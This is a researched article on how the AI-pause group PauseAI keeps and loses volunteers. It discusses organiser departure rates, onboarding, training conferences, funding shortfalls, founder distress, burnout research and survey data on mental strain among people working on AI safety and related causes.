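Local groups with few organisers are especially fragile. If each organiser has a 10% chance of leaving each month, the chance that at least one is still active a year later is 28% for a group with one organiser, 49% with two and 81% with five. This may be why some of PauseAI's early groups ended when one or two people got busy or moved away. The calculation assumes that people leave independently, which is optimistic for a group of friends.

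Newcomers probably leave much faster than people who have been around for a year, so a single average departure rate would hide when most people leave. PauseAI may soon be able to measure this. Da Rui and Fournes say it is setting up a database that will record when organisers contact people and whether those people respond.

### What seems to keep people

Da Rui and Fournes say that volunteers tend to stay because PauseAI gives them "real ownership of clearly bounded work" and tries to make sure they leave each meeting more capable and better connected. Da Rui and Fournes want to avoid a large, passive crowd that organisers call on for occasional favours. In the discussion under the appeal, one of them argued that people lose momentum when they feel borrowed for a project they aren't really helping to build.

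PauseAI UK's online platform lets volunteers claim a single task or take charge of a whole project, such as a local event or a visit to a politician. Volunteers also record their progress, so someone with a free evening after a busy month can catch up and help. This should help keep people whose spare time varies. PauseAI is considering the platform for the whole federation, but it has not said how many British volunteers finish one task and return for another.

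Many people disappear before anyone can give them a task. Will Petillo, who leads PauseAI's welcoming team, told Into AI Safety in 2025 that he messaged people who had joined the Discord server and ticked a box saying they wanted to help. About 5% replied. If only those people became active, every membership figure in the table above would fall by half. Some who didn't reply may have become active without his help, and ticking a box probably takes less commitment than filling in a volunteer application.

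Unanswered messages also affect the person doing the welcoming. Petillo called them "mini rejections" and the least enjoyable part of the job, though he had chosen the role because it had the fewest things that bothered him. His favourite part is talking to someone who arrives angry or in despair about AI, explaining what ordinary people can do, and watching their mood lift. He said he would happily send a few hundred messages for one conversation like that. The calls can comfort people, at least briefly, but we don't know how many of those he cheered up were still volunteering a few months later.

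PauseAI's training conferences, called PauseCons, have had more visible effects. At the first one, in London in 2025, dozens of volunteers learned about organising and the technical side of AI governance, then practised by handing out flyers and holding a protest. PauseAI UK says that one of them later initiated and funded the next conference, in Brussels. The Brussels conference led to the new Belgian chapter and another full-time organiser for the German one. The current leader of the Spanish chapter also attended it.

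These people stayed, but the conferences may not be the reason. Anyone who gives up a weekend to travel across Europe for training is already unusually committed, and some of them would have started chapters anyway. Da Rui and Fournes also mention that PauseAI's first team retreat produced no clear results, and that the group now plans events around what it wants them to achieve.

Social events require less commitment. PauseAI UK believes they build the sense of community that keeps people active for months and years. In September 2025 it threw a party for the publication of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The party gave frightened people a chance to spend an evening with others who didn't find their fears strange.

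Volunteers also need occasional victories, and a global treaty is too distant to provide them. In 2025, PauseAI volunteers and many other people asked US senators to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and PauseAI mentioned the result when it announced that it was hiring. PauseAI's letters are unlikely to have decided such a lopsided vote, but volunteers who wrote them could see that the Senate had done what they asked. Petillo thinks small gains by lobbyists sustain the wider movement by giving volunteers evidence that they are accomplishing something.

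### What drives people out

On most days, volunteers see no such evidence. Politicians often don't answer, and those who do rarely explain what changed their minds, so volunteers can think a letter failed when it worked. Even the Australian volunteer whose first meeting went so badly got further than those who receive no reply.

Getting no reply is harder to bear for someone who thinks lives depend on the answer. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, described this pressure in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a late 2023 conversation with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety. Meindertsma said that if he makes a mistake in an email to a politician, he feels he is putting other people's lives at risk. He also said that since he became active, more people than ever thought he was a lunatic.

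PauseAI can pay only a few people, and it can't promise to keep paying them. In 2025 a grant from its largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, let it advertise four paid jobs. By mid-2026 it was warning that it would run out of money in October. One reader asked how it planned to tell the volunteers and chapter organisers, who presumably wanted to know whether the central organisation would still exist in six months.

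PauseAI replied that it was being open about its finances but didn't want to worry and demotivate people unnecessarily. It had just heard of a donation that should fund it for another two months, until about December 2026. If the money ran out, it would go back to relying on volunteers. A founder of PauseAI Australia added that their chapter could carry on without central funding.

Some PauseAI chapters would survive a lack of money, which would mainly affect staff and people who volunteer full time in the hope of a job. A maths teacher who writes to politicians in the evenings can continue when a grant ends, but someone living on savings eventually has to find work. PauseAI could therefore keep most of its volunteers through a funding gap but lose many of the people who organise them. In their appeal, da Rui and Fournes asked for enough to hire a fundraiser, so that PauseAI would never again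 be "one grant away from closing".

When PauseAI stopped endorsing PauseAI US in 2026, it argued that a sustainable movement could not run on "an engine fuelled by personal drama and shaming", according to a passage quoted in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. This is plausible, because someone who joins in anger at a particular researcher may lose interest once the argument is over, and volunteers who see their leaders attack other people may fear being attacked next. But there are no figures on how long volunteers stay with either organisation, so nobody can show that the gentler approach keeps more of them.

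Conflict doesn't always end a person's activism. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Holly Elmore wrote that she had eventually lost "all the comforts of a community I loved" by campaigning for a pause. She mostly stopped posting on the EA Forum after its moderators reprimanded her, but continued to run PauseAI US. StopAI's founders also kept campaigning after they broke with PauseAI. If PauseAI ever published the rate at which people leave, the figure would include people who had only changed groups.

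### Distress and burnout

Meindertsma's distress in 2023 is the best documented in the movement. "I cry every other day," he told Meaker in *Safety First* (WIRED, 2023). He was 31, and each time he said goodbye to his parents or friends, he felt it could be the last.

He told Ivanov that he had thought about AI safety for seven years without feeling scared. Then GPT-4 came out, and he began to picture how things could go wrong in his own life. He cried every few days for about two months, and compared this to the grief of just having learned you have a fatal disease. He kept campaigning out of a sense of responsibility, though he found it far less fun than his regular job building databases. Sometimes he had to "hide from the truth in order to function".

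This was severe distress, but not necessarily burnout. The psychologist Christina Maslach, who published the standard questionnaire on burnout with Susan Jackson in 1981, divides it into three parts:

- **Exhaustion:** a person feels drained and has nothing left to give.
- **Cynicism:** they become cold or distant towards the work and the people it involves.
- **A reduced sense of accomplishment:** they feel that they are bad at the work or that it achieves nothing.

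Grief isn't on the list. A person can cry about AI every other day and still believe in the work, as Meindertsma seems to have done. He now sits on PauseAI's board. Someone who has stopped feeling anything about extinction and is sick of the weekly meetings would be closer to burnout, though an organiser watching for tears might not notice.

#### Research on other activists

For *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (2015), Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 American activists who had experienced burnout. Many blamed the culture of their organisations, where people treated self-sacrifice as proof of commitment and seldom talked about burnout. Gorski then interviewed 30 racial justice activists for *Fighting Racism, Battling Burnout* (2019). They described the emotional weight of the cause, the hostility of opponents, and how activists treated each other.

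If the same is true of PauseAI, it could prevent some burnout even if the future of AI remains just as frightening. However, both studies recruited only people who had burned out, so they can't show how common burnout is or whether activists who coped well had worked in kinder organisations.

One former animal rights campaigner's account closely fits these findings. The campaigner came to believe that anyone who didn't work as hard as possible for the animals was a moral failure, and eventually burned out. After a painful breakup, the campaigner realised that total devotion to the cause had damaged the friendships that might have helped, and quit the job to travel. Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of leaving PauseAI after working there full-time. Perhaps few people have left in this way, or those who did would rather not write about it.

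#### A survey of people in related work

The closest survey covers people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar problems. Clearer Thinking, which develops self-improvement tools, ran it in 2026, and its founder, Spencer Greenberg, discussed the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and most were between 25 and 45.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
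|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The last three figures come from *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, an EA Forum post about the survey. Few respondents seemed to have an anxiety or depressive disorder. Most were still functioning but found it hard to rest.

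These percentages probably don't apply directly to pause activists. Clearer Thinking recruited through an open invitation to a survey about psychological challenges, which would appeal most to people who had some. It also invited people who had left this kind of work, but they were less likely to see the invitation. Respondents decided for themselves what "burnout" meant, so 59% is not the share who would meet Maslach's definition.

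The strain may also have less to do with fear of extinction than it seems. A commenter on the EA Forum post compared the results with surveys of early-career academics, 51% of whom had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems. The questions differed, but the figures are similar enough to suggest that insecure jobs and long hours explain much of the distress in both groups. Another commenter objected that AI safety is much better funded than academia, but the first replied that much of the field consists of short fellowships and temporary grants, so jobs are often insecure anyway.

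This explanation fits PauseAI at least as well. Its full-time volunteers have less security than most academics, since many have no salary. If so, some of the remedies would be ordinary, such as a year's guaranteed pay, fixed hours and holiday cover.

### Does a short deadline keep people going?

Most activists can reasonably expect to survive if their campaign fails. Some PauseAI volunteers think that if theirs fails, they will be dead within a few years. That belief might stop them from giving up, or it might exhaust them.

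Greenberg thinks constant fear wears people out. As Rodriguez (2026) summarises his argument, fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and they can't live like that for months or years. They get scared and work frantically, then collapse and need to rest, a pattern he calls "boom and bust". He draws a comparison with Olympic athletes, who don't push their bodies to the limit every day in training because they would get injured.

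Unlike an athlete who knows the date of a race, volunteers don't know how long they have, and the best pace depends on that. Suppose one volunteer works 40 hours a week for six months, then burns out and quits. Another works eight hours a week and never stops. The second volunteer needs two and a half years to match the first one's total. If AI kills everyone before then, the first volunteer will have done more, and the advice to slow down would have reduced the movement's total work.

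But few people can be confident that the end is so near. In late 2023 Meindertsma thought things could go wrong within months or a few years. Three years later, PauseAI needed experienced organisers more than ever. A volunteer who burned out in mid-2024 would have missed PauseAI's expansion in 2026, while one who worked steadily could have trained dozens of newcomers by then.

PauseAI's leaders sometimes ask for a sprint. In a 2026 appeal, Fournes urged people to call in favours, work overtime and act "over a matter of days, not weeks or months". He told those who work in AI safety to drop everything else and contact politicians and journalists. This is compatible with Greenberg's view that fear is good for short bursts of effort. But AI news seldom calms down for long, and if every new model or resignation justifies another sprint, volunteers will never get the rest that is supposed to follow.

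There is also some evidence that urgency helps people continue, as long as they have something to do. Some people Clearer Thinking surveyed said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. One American volunteer grew increasingly afraid of extinction over about a year, broke down in tears one evening, and then started a local group alone. The volunteer still feels anxious when taking action and depressed when not, but the anxiety is now about talking to people and preparing presentations. They tell newcomers that anyone in an acute crisis should put recovery first, since others will carry on the work in the meantime.

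Effort and stress may be hard to separate because they have the same source. A commenter on the EA Forum post argued that people work so hard on AI safety and become so anxious because they believe the stakes are enormous and too few people are helping. If so, making them less anxious could also make them less willing to give up their free time.

Of those surveyed, 68% had trouble switching off from work and only 22% mentioned fear of dying, which suggests that this fear is not the main thing that wears people down. The comparison is rough because the sample included people who work on animal welfare, who have no particular reason to fear dying from that problem. Groups can also do more about trouble switching off than about fear of dying, by giving people tasks that end and making it normal to take a month off.

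The people who stay longest may be those who can put the danger out of their minds. Meindertsma thinks the AI safety field attracts such people because they can reason about catastrophes without feeling bad. When Ivanov was too ill to work for a couple of months, he noticed he was thinking much less about AI risk and realised he could choose to live that way. He went back to AI safety, partly because he finds it fun. Someone who found it as unpleasant as Meindertsma did might not have returned after recovering.
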